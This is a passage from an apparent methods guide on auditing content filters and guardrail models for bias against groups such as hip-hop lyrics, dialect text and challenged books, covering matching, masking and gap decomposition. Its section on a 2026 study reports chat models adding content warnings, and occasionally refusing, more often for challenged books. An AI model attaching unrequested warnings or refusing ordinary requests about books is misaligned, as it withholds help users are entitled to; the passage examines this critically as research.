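Matching reduced the gaps in length and violence but roughly doubled the gap in popularity. The remaining gaps are large because the hip-hop song in every pair is longer, more violent and more popular than its partner, so the differences don't cancel out across pairs. If the filter flagged more of the hip-hop songs, length or violence could still be the reason. The auditor could tighten the calipers and lose more songs, or collect more country songs. Collecting more songs is usually better, because matching works best when one group has many more candidates than the other needs.

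There is no agreed limit for an acceptable difference. Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, reports that some researchers treat 0.1 as a meaningful imbalance, while *Early Parenting Program as Intervention Strategy for Emotional Distress in First-Time Mothers* mentions a guideline of 0.25. A stricter limit makes sense for features that strongly affect the outcome. For most filters, a difference of 0.1 in sexual content probably matters more than the same difference in publication year.

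Sample size also affects how large a difference chance can produce. Austin shows that if two independent groups of *n* items have the same true average, their standardised difference will fall within ±1.96√(2/*n*) in 95% of samples. With 200 works in each group, that is about ±0.2. Even random assignment would leave roughly a third of features outside the 0.1 limit, so an auditor with 200 pairs has to match well to do better than chance.

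Austin's data provide a good example of a balance table. He compared heart attack patients who left hospital with a prescription for statins, which lower cholesterol, to those who left without one. Before matching, 58% of the first group and 19% of the second had a history of high blood fats, a standardised difference of 0.91. After matching, the figures were 47.0% and 46.7%, a standardised difference of 0.006, and none of the 24 features had a difference above 0.03. The before and after tables let readers see how unequal the groups were at first and how much matching reduced the differences.

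### Propensity scores

Austin reached that balance with a propensity score, the estimated probability that an item belongs to one of the two groups, given its features. For songs, the auditor would train a simple statistical model to predict whether a song is hip-hop or country from its length, decade, violence and popularity. The auditor would then match a hip-hop song that the model gives a 70% chance of being hip-hop with a country song that has a similar score. A common caliper, or maximum difference between matched scores, is 0.2 standard deviations of the score's log odds.

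A propensity score replaces many separate calipers with a single number, so more works can be matched. But works can get the same score for different reasons. One song might score 70% because it is long and another because it is violent. If the model is good, these differences cancel out across hundreds of pairs, but any one pair may look absurd. *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching* (Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen, 2020) gives the example of Chinese social media, where a propensity score might pair a post about a protest with a pornographic one because censors were equally likely to remove both.

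The auditor has to check the balance of the original features, because similar paired scores aren't enough. Austin calls comparing the scores uninformative, since a badly built model can produce closely matching scores for works that still differ.

### Matching on the text itself

Some features are hard to score by hand. Roberts and colleagues developed a method that matches documents by their words instead. It begins with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together, called topics, and estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. The method also scores how typical each document's wording is of one of the groups of documents being compared. Two documents match if the same topics are present in both and their wording scores fall in the same range. By default, a topic counts as present when it makes up more than 10% of the document.

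A test of the method used 3,201 real articles about international relations, with invented outcomes that set the true difference between the two groups at −0.2. The one feature that distorted the comparison, whether an article used quantitative methods, was left out of the data given to the method. Over 1,000 simulations, the estimates missed the true value by an average of 0.113 with a raw comparison, 0.034 with matching on topics alone, and 0.022 with the full method. The text evidently contained most of the missing information, but the method's 95% confidence intervals included the true value only 83% of the time.

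Matching on text poses a problem in a filter audit that it didn't in these simulations, because the outcome is the filter's response to that text. If an auditor matched on every aspect of the text, the two works in each pair would be identical, and a consistent filter would treat them identically. The audit would then find no disparity, however harsh the filter was on a dialect. Matching on the wording score is especially risky because it would pair the hip-hop songs that sound least like hip-hop with the country songs that sound most like it. It seems better to match on topics but not wording, at least when dialect is part of the question.

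Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2018) took a similar precaution in *Matching with Text Data* when they studied political bias in the news. To compare how outlets covered the same stories, they matched articles on nouns and verbs only, so that the matching would not remove the slant they were trying to measure.

They had first compared 130 ways of matching 1,796 articles from Fox News with 1,565 from CNN. Thirteen produced no pairs. Online readers then rated a sample of the pairs from 0 (unrelated) to 10 (about the same event). One method produced 1,605 pairs with an estimated average rating of 1.4. A stricter version of it averaged 5.7 but produced only 50 pairs. Comparing the articles' full word counts worked best. One method of this kind produced 582 pairs with an average rating of 7.1, so a poor method can produce both fewer pairs and worse ones.

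That ranking may not hold for novels or songs. News outlets often report the same plane crash, and their articles can be matched by the flight number, but two novels rarely describe the same events. Comparing the counts of every word might pair two novels because both have a hero called Jack. Mozer and colleagues recommend testing several methods on the material being matched.

Newer methods use embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text's meaning. Embeddings can capture the similarity between "pistol" and "revolver", but they may lose details that matter to a filter. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) shows that embeddings can control for a confound only if they preserve the information behind it. Researchers who use ready-made embeddings have to assume that they do.

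Whatever the method, someone should read a sample of the pairs. Roberts and colleagues published several from their study of Chinese censorship, in which they matched censored posts to similar uncensored ones. One pair is two almost identical reports about a young weightlifter's failure at the Olympics. Another matches an angry, obscene post about police in the city of Shifang with a calm announcement that the city has cancelled the project people were protesting about. Both posts are about the same events, but a toxicity classifier would probably treat them very differently. Their method also ignores length unless the researcher adds it as a separate feature, so it could pair a haiku with an epic on the same subject.

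Mozer and colleagues also show how to match more than two groups. They chose a representative set of 150 articles as a template, then found the 150 most similar articles from each of 13 news outlets. Proebsting and colleagues compared nine groups of films that differed greatly in genre. They could have used a template of 150 plots covering typical subjects to compare more similar films from each group, if every group had enough suitable films.

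### An audit of 400 challenged and unchallenged books

Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, used matched sets of books to study how chat models discuss controversial works. They used American Library Association (ALA) records to select 200 titles that people had formally asked US schools or libraries to remove or restrict. They matched these by era and genre with 200 titles from the literary canon and bestseller lists that, they said, had no documented challenge.

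In February 2026 the team asked six models 17 questions about each book and collected 40,800 answers. Some questions were neutral, such as a request for a plot summary. Others described a situation, such as a parent deciding whether a 14-year-old should read the book. A program searched the answers for refusals, cautionary phrases such as "mature content", and hedges such as "depends on". The team checked a tenth of the answers by hand and agreed with the program 94% of the time.

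As in Mason City, the models received only each book's title and author, not its text. Their answers could therefore reflect news reports about the challenges, and they are weak evidence of how a filter would treat the text.

#### Refusals

The models refused only 30 times, or in 0.07% of answers. Of those refusals, 27 concerned challenged books and 3 concerned the others, with 20,400 answers for each group. The refusal rate was therefore nine times as high for challenged books, a difference of about 0.12 percentage points (0.13% versus 0.01%).

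Both figures are correct, but they can give very different impressions. In 10,000 questions about challenged books, a user would get about 12 more refusals than in 10,000 about unchallenged books, which would hardly restrict anyone's access to information. The ninefold ratio sounds alarming because the comparison rate is so close to zero. It is also unstable, since three more refusals for unchallenged books would have lowered it to 4.5 and two fewer would have raised it to 27. When events are this rare, an auditor should report the counts and the difference alongside any ratio.

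DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus produced 17 of the 27 refusals about challenged books. Yu and colleagues didn't publish a count for each title, so a few books may account for many of the refusals.

#### Warnings

Warnings were far more common, and every model gave more of them for challenged books:

| Model | Challenged | Unchallenged | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.7% | 29.3% | 8.4 |
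| Qwen-Plus | 42.0% | 32.6% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 36.3% | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 30.1% | 11.4 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 51.9% | 39.1% | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.9% | 32.6% | 15.3 |

The models also hedged more often about challenged books, by 2 to 5 points, but the length of their answers hardly differed. Yu and colleagues concluded that chat models now handle such books with warnings rather than refusals. Models from six companies almost never refused, which supports that conclusion for questions of this kind. The reason challenged books attract more warnings is less clear.

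#### How closely the books match

Yu and colleagues wrote that their pairing held reading level, thematic complexity and cultural prominence constant, "isolating the effect of challenge status". They didn't publish a balance table or a list of pairs. Their significance tests treated the two sets as independent groups, so the analysis didn't use the pairing. The tests also didn't account for the similarity of the 102 answers about each book.

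The titles the researchers named don't look closely matched. The oldest of the 13 challenged books in their sample list is *Animal Farm*, from 1945. Of the nine books they named as unchallenged, or as typical of the violent classics in the unchallenged set, six are from the nineteenth century, including *Pride and Prejudice* and *War and Peace*. All nine are novels for older readers, while the challenged books include *And Tango Makes Three*, a picture book, and *Gender Queer*, a graphic memoir. The complete lists might be better balanced, but readers can't check them.

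The clearest imbalance is in sexual content. Yu and colleagues used the ALA's records and a manual check of a fifth of the books to estimate that about 65% of the challenged books contained sexual content, compared with about 5% of the others. The standardised difference is about 1.6, well above the 0.1 limit that some researchers use.

This difference could produce the whole warning gap. Suppose a model has no information about book challenges but warns more often about books with sexual content. The share of such books differs by 60 points between the two sets, so warning about them just 19 points more often would produce a gap of 11.4 points (0.60 × 19), slightly more than the average gap of 11.2. A careful librarian might show a similar pattern. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a book's contents from the effect of its reputation.

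Yu and colleagues argued that the models exaggerated the link between challenged books and sex, because 87.5% of answers about those books mentioned sexual content. But 44.5% of answers about the unchallenged books also mentioned it, when the true figure was supposedly 5%. The gap between the two groups was therefore 43 points in the models' answers, smaller than the estimated real gap of 60. An answer can also mention sexual content to say that a book has none, so these rates are a poor measure of how often the models described a book as sexual.

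#### *The Kite Runner*

One of the unchallenged books is Khaled Hosseini's *The Kite Runner*, a novel about Afghanistan that includes the rape of a boy. In a footnote, Yu and colleagues acknowledged "isolated library challenges" but justified including the novel by saying that it "appears on no ALA Most Challenged list". That is wrong, because the novel is number 11 on the American Library Association's *Top 100 Most Frequently Challenged Books* for 2010–2019, one of the lists from which the team drew its challenged books. It was also in the association's annual top tens for 2008, 2012, 2014 and 2017.

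One misplaced book out of 200 can't change the averages much, and moving it would probably widen the gap slightly. The error matters more because it suggests that nobody systematically checked the comparison set against the lists. Even a thorough check would miss many challenges, since the association estimates that 82% to 97% go unreported. Some of the other "unchallenged" books have probably faced complaints too, which would tend to hide any effect of being challenged.

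#### The question that produced the largest gap

The gap also depended heavily on the question. It was largest, at 19 points, when the team asked for a neutral library catalogue note explaining why the book "has been challenged or restricted in some places". This is a reasonable request for facts about a challenged book, but it rests on a false premise for *Jane Eyre*, which the team chose because it supposedly had no such history.

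The scoring makes the problem worse, because the program counted the word "explicit" as a warning. For all 13 titles on the American Library Association's *Top 13 Most Challenged Books of 2022*, the recorded reasons include a claim that the book was sexually explicit. A model that accurately reported this claim would be scored as warning the user, even if it called the claim unfair. Much of the 19-point gap may therefore come from models repeating the public record rather than from caution.

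This question doesn't account for the overall result, however. The 17 gaps average 9.1 points, and the other 16 average 8.4. (The gaps for the six models average 11.2 points. That should equal the 9.1, since both averages cover the same answers, but Yu and colleagues didn't explain the discrepancy.) A request for a lesson plan for tenth-graders, which didn't mention challenges, produced a gap of 18.8 points. That is better evidence that models treat the two sets differently, although a teacher might reasonably want a warning about a sex scene.

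At the other extreme, the gap was −1.5 points when the team asked for a book's "most controversial or explicit scenes". They thought the question made the models cautious about every book. The models may also have just repeated the word "explicit" from the question, which the program would have counted as a warning in either set. An auditor can catch such problems by running the scoring program on a few answers that report a complaint without endorsing it.

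### Works without a partner

Yu and colleagues would have had to drop some of their books to get a closer match. To separate reputation from content, they would have needed unchallenged books from the same decade, in the same form, for readers of the same age and with a similar amount of sex. A young adult novel might have several matches, but *Gender Queer* might have none, because there are few widely read graphic memoirs about gender identity and campaigners have objected to many books on the subject.

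Discarding works that have no match changes what the audit measures. When Roberts and colleagues matched international relations articles by women to similar articles by men or mixed teams, the matched women's articles were on average three years older than women's articles as a whole. They were also 8 percentage points more likely to have a tenured author, and they dealt more with security and less with international organisations. Roberts and colleagues found that women's articles received 6.5 fewer citations, compared with 4.7 fewer in an earlier study that used hand-coded topics. Some of the difference between the two estimates could come from the different mix of articles.

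In a filter audit, the discarded works may be the ones the filter treats most harshly. Suppose an auditor starts with 200 hip-hop songs and 200 country songs, all of which should pass, and finds partners for 120 of each:

| | Hip-hop flagged | Country flagged | Disparity ratio (hip-hop to country) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs with a partner | 12 of 120 (10%) | 9 of 120 (7.5%) | 1.3 |
| Songs without a partner | 36 of 80 (45%) | 5 of 80 (6%) | 7.2 |
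| All songs | 48 of 200 (24%) | 14 of 200 (7%) | 3.4 |

The matched result suggests a fairly small disparity, but it leaves out three quarters of the wrongly flagged hip-hop songs, which the auditor discarded. Their performers and listeners are affected just as much. The ratio of 7.2 doesn't prove that the filter is biased against the discarded songs, because the unmatched country songs may be much shorter and milder. To test for bias, the auditor would need long, violent country songs, which the sample lacks.

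Regression doesn't remove this difficulty, because it can produce an estimate for the unmatched songs only by assuming that the pattern among shorter and milder country songs continues into a range where there are no country songs. Stuart regards matching and regression as complementary, and one benefit of matching is that it shows where comparable works are missing. An auditor who publishes only the ratio for the pairs hides this information from readers. Reporting the number of discarded works, their features and their flag rates would let readers see which part of the gap the matching has tested and which part remains unexplained.

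## Separating vocabulary from group membership

Auditors can match songs on length or decade without much argument, but matching them on vocabulary is more contentious. Hip-hop lyrics contain more swear words than country lyrics, memoirs about racism quote more slurs, and some novelists write dialogue in spellings that rarely appear in a filter's other inputs. Filters react to such words, so vocabulary can be a confound. But adjusting for every difference in vocabulary may hide the harm that prompted the audit.

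### The C4 blocklist

The problem became widely known through C4, a collection of web pages that Google researchers assembled to train the language model T5. They discarded every page that contained any word from a blocklist originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting obscene searches. The list contains "porn" and "sex" as well as slurs, including the reclaimed spelling of the n-word.

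*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version made without the blocklist. It sorts the pages by dialect, using a model that Blodgett's team built from tweets. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The disparity ratio of African American English to white-aligned English is nearly 7.

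Much of the discarded text had little to do with sex. When the team grouped 100,000 removed pages by vocabulary, the largely sexual groups held 31% of them, while others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Among pages containing the identity terms the team checked, those with words for sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed. The team also read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the pages in that small sample were therefore at least arguably the kind the list was meant to remove.

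The 42% figure depends on the dialect model, which is less reliable on web pages than on tweets. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English read 1,054 texts that the model had picked out from C4 and its unfiltered version. They found features of the dialect in only 23% of the texts that the model was most confident about. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from pages about rap rather than pages written in the dialect.

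### Finding the words that differ

To control for vocabulary, an auditor first needs to know which words differ between the groups. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, used US senators' speeches on abortion to show that simple comparisons produce odd results. When they subtracted one party's rate of using each word from the other's, common words such as "to" and "the" ranked highest. When they used ratios instead, obscure words ranked highest, with "bankruptcy" among the most Democratic. Neither method accounts for how much a count can vary by chance.

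Their remedy adds some imaginary occurrences of each word to both groups, in proportion to how common the word is in general. Statisticians call this an informative Dirichlet prior. It pulls the estimates for rare words towards no difference. Let *y*₁ and *y*₂ be the number of times each group uses the word, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the groups' total word counts, *a* the imaginary occurrences of this word, and *A* the imaginary occurrences of all words together. The log-odds ratio is

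*δ* = log[(*y*₁ + *a*) / (*n*₁ + *A* − *y*₁ − *a*)] − log[(*y*₂ + *a*) / (*n*₂ + *A* − *y*₂ − *a*)]

and dividing it by its approximate standard error gives a score for ranking the words:

*z* = *δ* / √(1/(*y*₁ + *a*) + 1/(*y*₂ + *a*))

Suppose an auditor has 100,000 words of hip-hop lyrics and 100,000 words of country lyrics, and sets *A* to 10,000. These are the results for two invented words:

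| Word | Hip-hop uses | Country uses | *a* | *δ* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A swear word | 120 | 60 | 9 | 0.63 | 4.2 |
| A brand of watch | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.04 | 1.3 |

The brand has a much larger log-odds ratio, but the ratio is based on four occurrences, so its *z* is below the conventional threshold of 1.96. An auditor who tests thousands of words should set a higher threshold, since some words will exceed 1.96 by chance.

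For lyrics, it is also safer to count the songs that contain a word than the word's total occurrences. The formula treats every occurrence as separate evidence, but a single chorus can repeat a word 40 times.

A word that differs between the groups matters only if it also affects the filter's output. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) checked both conditions in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*. They ran Perspective on 73 million tweets from seven countries, including India, Nigeria and Mexico. Using the log-odds method and a second test, they found between 260 and 666 words per country that were unusually common in tweets that Perspective scored as toxic. They then replaced "person" with the nouns and names from these lists in 33 template sentences, such as "You are a person".

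Some words hardly changed the scores, so they had only appeared alongside whatever was raising Perspective's scores. Others, such as "muslim" and "feminist", raised the scores of many sentences. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. Indian volunteers rated the words that raised scores as no more offensive than the words that hardly changed them.

Perspective also made the opposite mistake in the test, giving a low score to a sentence with a common Hindi obscenity and 0.97 to its English equivalent. An auditor who assumed that all swear words raise the score would therefore adjust for some that don't.

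### Regression and masking

Once the auditor knows which words matter, one option is to pair works that use them at similar rates. Another is regression, for instance

log odds of a flag = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (1 for hip-hop, 0 for country) + *b*₂ × (listed words per 1,000 words)

Here *b*₁ describes how much more likely a flag is for a hip-hop song than for a country song with the same rate of listed words. The equation assumes that each additional listed word per 1,000 multiplies the odds by the same factor. A filter that reacts strongly to the first swear word and hardly at all to the tenth breaks this assumption, which can bias *b*₁. Counting swear words, slurs, dialect forms and rare words separately also helps, because the filter may treat each kind differently.

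Pairing and regression compare different works, and a song with more swearing may also have more violence. Masking avoids this problem by comparing each work with an edited version of itself. The auditor replaces the listed words in each work, runs the filter again and counts how many flags disappear in each group.

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tested the effect of vocabulary using tweets in African American English. They trained two classifiers on the collections of labelled tweets that Sap and colleagues had examined, then replaced swear words with inoffensive words of similar meaning, which worked for about 6,000 tweets. The share that the classifiers labelled hateful, abusive or offensive fell by roughly 20 to 30%. The team also examined four kinds of dialect grammar, such as distinctive auxiliary verbs, and found that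 the classifiers treated them all similarly.

The result suggests that swearing matters more than grammar, but many of the flags remained after the rewording. Because the reworded tweets were all in African American English, the experiment also doesn't show how much the gap with white-aligned English would shrink. If the same replacements removed the same share of flags on white-aligned tweets, the disparity ratio would not change.

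The choice of replacement can affect the result. A reader, and perhaps a filter, can still recognize a swear word masked with asterisks, while deleting the word can leave a broken sentence. A mild synonym usually works better. As a control, the auditor can replace an equal number of unlisted words in another copy of each work. If flags disappear there too, damage to the text partly explains the result.

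A gap can be hard to remove even when we know which words cause it. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested existing debiasing methods on swear words, slurs and identity terms, and separately on dialect. The methods had limited success with both, and correcting the labels in the training data worked better than adjusting the classifier.

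### Splitting the gap in two

An auditor can also estimate how much of a gap is associated with differences in vocabulary. The usual method is named after the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa and the economist Ronald Oaxaca. In a hypothetical example, readers have approved 200 hip-hop songs and 200 country songs for thirteen-year-olds, so every flag is a false positive. The auditor sorts the songs by how many listed words they contain.

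| Listed words | Hip-hop songs | Hip-hop flagged | Country songs | Country flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 2 (5%) | 120 | 3 (2.5%) |
| 1 to 5 | 60 | 12 (20%) | 60 | 6 (10%) |
| 6 or more | 100 | 50 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| All | 200 | 64 (32%) | 200 | 17 (8.5%) |

The raw gap is 23.5 percentage points. Some of it arises because half of the hip-hop songs are in the bottom category, compared with a tenth of the country songs. The rest arises because the filter flags hip-hop songs more often within every category. Let *p* be the share of a group's songs in a category and *r* the flag rate there, with H for hip-hop and C for country. Then

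gap = Σ (*p*ᴴ − *p*ᶜ) × (*r*ᴴ + *r*ᶜ)/2 + Σ (*r*ᴴ − *r*ᶜ) × (*p*ᴴ + *p*ᶜ)/2

where Σ means adding up the categories. The first sum is the part that vocabulary explains:

(0.2 − 0.6) × 3.75% + (0.3 − 0.3) × 15% + (0.5 − 0.1) × 45% = 16.5 points

The second is the part left over:

2.5% × 0.4 + 10% × 0.3 + 10% × 0.3 = 7 points

Vocabulary therefore explains about 70% of the gap, but a different choice of weights would change this share. The formula weights the differences in vocabulary by the average of the two groups' flag rates. The explained part would be 15 points with the country rates alone and 18 with the hip-hop rates alone. Oaxaca's version replaces the categories with a regression for each group and requires the same choice, so an auditor should report the range.

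"Explained" has a narrow statistical meaning here. Songs with many swear words may also be more violent, in which case the decomposition attributes some of the effect of violence to vocabulary. Masking the listed words can show this. Suppose the auditor masks them in all 400 songs, and the filter now flags 40 hip-hop songs (20%) and 11 country songs (5.5%). The gap has fallen by 9 points to 14.5, so the words themselves produced only 9 of the 16.5 points attributed to vocabulary. The other 7.5 points probably came from something that tends to accompany swearing.

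The remaining 7 points could reflect a reaction to dialect or to artists' names, or a difference in drug references that nobody measured.

### A confound or the cause of the harm

In the C4 case, an auditor who compared only pages with the same listed words would find no gap, because the blocklist discarded every page with a listed word and kept every page without one. Any blocklist would pass this test, even one made up of the words "gay" and "lesbian". Yet the C4 list removed so much dialect text that Deas and colleagues found every grammatical feature they tracked to be rarer afterwards, including sentences without "is", such as "he running". The list had no rule about grammar, and it removed the dialect text because that text contained listed words.

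Economists and lawyers have argued about the same problem in employment. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) discusses the Duke Power Company, which in 1955 began to require a high school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded many Black employees, and the US Supreme Court found in 1971 that a diploma had little to do with doing the job well. A statistician who compared Black employees only with white employees who had the same education would have found a smaller racial gap, because that comparison would have removed the effect of the rule under challenge.

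Jung and colleagues use the term included-variable bias for the error of adjusting for factors that don't justify a decision, which can hide discrimination. Leaving out a legitimate reason causes omitted-variable bias, which can suggest discrimination where there is none. They propose adjusting only for the estimated chance of the outcome that the decision is supposed to prevent or detect. When police search pedestrians for weapons, that is the chance of finding one. Other features, such as clothing or neighbourhood, count only as far as they help to predict a weapon.

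They applied the method to 2.2 million police stops in New York City between 2008 and 2011. Black and Hispanic pedestrians were more likely to be searched than white pedestrians with the same estimated chance of carrying a weapon. An ordinary regression that adjusted for everything in the records showed a substantially smaller disparity, so the extra controls made the police look fairer than they were by this standard.

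An auditor of filters could adapt the idea by asking ten readers whether each song suits a thirteen-year-old. The share who object would replace the chance of finding a weapon, and swearing would count only as far as it made readers object. The share is better than a pass or fail because it shows how close each song is to the line. If the hip-hop songs passed by six votes to four and the country songs unanimously, a careful filter might reasonably flag more of the hip-hop songs. The readers shouldn't know the genre or the artist, given how the rap label affected people in the lyric experiments. Even so, the audit would miss any bias the readers share with the filter, which is also the problem with the crowd workers' labels on tweets.

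There is a good argument for adjusting directly for swearing in some audits. If a school has promised parents that its music service will play no songs with swear words, the filter is correct to flag a song with 30 of them, whoever performs it. An auditor who counts that flag as a mistake is disputing the school's policy. But this argument applies only to words the policy prohibits, not to "gay" or dialect forms such as "finna".

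It therefore makes sense to adjust in two steps. The auditor first adjusts for the words that the operator openly prohibits, then for all the other words that are typical of one group. If most of the gap disappears in the first step, the argument is about the policy. If it disappears only in the second, the filter is penalising words that nobody decided to ban. In the invented song audit, each figure answers a different question:

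| Measure | Gap | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 23.5 points | How much more often does the filter block acceptable hip-hop songs than acceptable country songs? |
| Adjusted gap | 7 points | How much more often does it block hip-hop songs when the number of listed words is similar? |
| Gap after masking | 14.5 points | How large would the gap be if none of the songs contained the listed words? |

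The raw gap shows what listeners lose. The other two help an operator find the cause, and the gap after masking roughly predicts the gap that would remain if the filter ignored those words.

### Sexual words and gender in web text

The 2026 comparison of four training-data filters with three guardrail models also measured how often each system flagged mentions of different groups in sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two of the filters are blocklists, namely the C4 list, which researchers call the Shutterstock list, and Hatebase, a list of slurs and similar terms. The other two, the Dolma filter and HateBERT, are toxicity classifiers.

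| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma filter | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

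The three guardrail models and the Shutterstock list flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. The other three filters showed no such gap. The team reported that the systems' decisions were strongly associated with words on blocklists, and the regional results fit that conclusion. Across the ten world regions with published rates, the share of sentences flagged by the Shutterstock list correlates with the shares flagged by Qwen3Guard (0.93), Llama Guard (0.92) and MD-Judge (0.73). These correlations compare regional averages, so they don't prove that the systems flagged the same sentences.

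The published rates also allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap the listed words explain. Llama Guard flagged 21.5% of the cisgender mentions, and 48.5% of all cisgender mentions contain a Shutterstock word. If it flagged only sentences with a listed word, and at the same rate for both groups, that rate would be 44%, and it would flag 34% of the transgender mentions. It actually flagged 38.1%, so the presence of a listed word can account for at most 12.5 of the 16.6 points between the groups. The rest might come from a reaction to transgender people, or from sentences with several sexual words or with sexual words that aren't on the list. For MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, the presence of a listed word could account for the entire gap.

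These rates don't show how much text about each group a developer would lose, because the sentences are far from typical. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied the same Shutterstock list to Common Crawl sentences that named people with Wikipedia pages. It removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women, 3% of those of women from formerly colonised countries or minorities, and 2.3% and 1.6% for the corresponding groups of men. The list matched half the sentences in one sample and a few percent in the other, so the two samples must contain very different material, even allowing for the different kinds of mention.

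Occupation helps explain the gap between women and men. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests of word lists and toxicity classifiers, "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, although it wasn't among the five most common overall. An auditor who left out pornographic actors might find that the filters treat female and male novelists alike. That would be useful to know, but the removed mentions of women would still be missing.

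The lists also match text that has nothing to do with sex or hate. The Shutterstock list's most frequent matches included "dick", which must sometimes be a man's name in sentences about famous people. One of the most frequent Hatebase matches was "married to".

In the 2026 comparison, two people read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrail models flagged. Whether those flags were mistakes depends on the standard used, and the readers were judging whether text belonged in training data. They sometimes wanted to keep escort advertisements so that sex workers would remain visible, but they marked similar ones for removal because those advertisements treated women as commodities. An operator who wants no escort advertisements would consider many of the same flags correct.

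### The figure for Central America

The most extreme result was for Central America. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned the region or its people, compared with 26.2% for other regions combined. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7% of the Central America sentences, and MD-Judge flagged 65.9%. These rates alone do not establish that the guardrail models have learned a severe prejudice against Central Americans.

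The other filters' results suggest a different explanation, which is that the sentences probably resemble one another closely. They may come from a few pornographic or escort sites, or repeat the same menu or advertisement on thousands of pages. Most of the systems flagged nearly all of the sentences or nearly none. The Shutterstock list, which is mainly sexual, matched 99.3% of them. That is implausible for a varied sample of text about Guatemala or Costa Rica, which would include news, football and travel. The Dolma filter flagged only 8.1%, and Hatebase 0.2%, so the sentences are also unlikely to be abuse of Central Americans.

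Repetition could easily produce the 95.9% figure. If 94% of the sentences were copies of one advertisement that Llama Guard flags, and it flagged the rest at the 26.2% rate for other regions, the overall flag rate would be 95.6%. The flag rates alone can't confirm this, so an auditor would have to count how many different sentences and websites the sample contains, remove the duplicates, limit each site to a few sentences and recalculate. Template sentences such as "My neighbour is from Honduras" would test separately whether a country's name raises the score. Until someone does both, the 95.9% is better treated as a description of an unusual set of web pages than as evidence of how Llama Guard would handle a Honduran novel.

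### Hip-hop lyrics in training data

The same questions apply to song lyrics when developers choose training data. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters that score web text for language, toxicity or quality. They compared pages that the dialect model confidently assigned to African American English with an equal number in white-aligned English. Thirteen filters gave the white-aligned pages better scores on average, which would make developers more likely to keep them. The white-aligned pages were about 50% longer, which may have contributed to their better scores.

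A second test compared three kinds of text associated with African American English: 10,000 hip-hop songs, 50,000 tweets and transcripts of recorded conversations. Twelve of the 16 filters favored the tweets over the lyrics, and 11 favored the conversations over both. Because all three represent the same dialect, a general penalty for its grammar can't easily explain the ranking. Deas and colleagues noted that natural conversation is less likely to contain the distinctive vocabulary of lyrics and tweets. That fits Harris and colleagues' findings on swearing, although lyrics also differ from conversation in rhyme, repetition and line breaks.

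The experiment comes close to an audit of songs, but it has no country or rock lyrics for comparison, so it can't rule out that the filters penalize all lyrics. The results are also average scores, so they don't show how many songs a developer would discard at a given threshold.

It is also not obvious that a developer should keep more rap. Deas and colleagues found that about 15% of the African American English documents in the unfiltered version of C4, and 12% of those left after the blocklist, shared sequences of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. They argued that a model trained on the dialect largely through lyrics will learn a distorted version of how its speakers talk. Their readers judged 28.9% of the remaining dialect texts inappropriate for a model to produce and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. But the readers agreed little more than chance on the first question and no more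 than chance on the second, so their judgements are a poor standard for deciding which lyrics a filter should remove.

An auditor could test the role of vocabulary more directly by adding 10,000 country songs and masking the swear words and slurs in both genres. If the hip-hop songs still scored worse, the auditor could change the dialect spellings next, and then compare songs on similar subjects.

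## Running long works through a filter

The comparisons so far require a single verdict for each work. A song's lyrics usually fit in one request, but a novel or television script may have to go through the filter in dozens of pieces, and the auditor must then combine the results into one. The auditor's choices in this process can create or hide a gap between groups.

### Preparing and submitting the text

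An auditor starts by removing anything that isn't part of the work, such as the headings on lyrics sites that name the performer or the copyright pages in e-books. The same cleaning rules should apply to every group. If the hip-hop lyrics come from a site that prints swear words in full and the country lyrics from one that replaces them with asterisks, the filter will receive different text for reasons unrelated to the songs.

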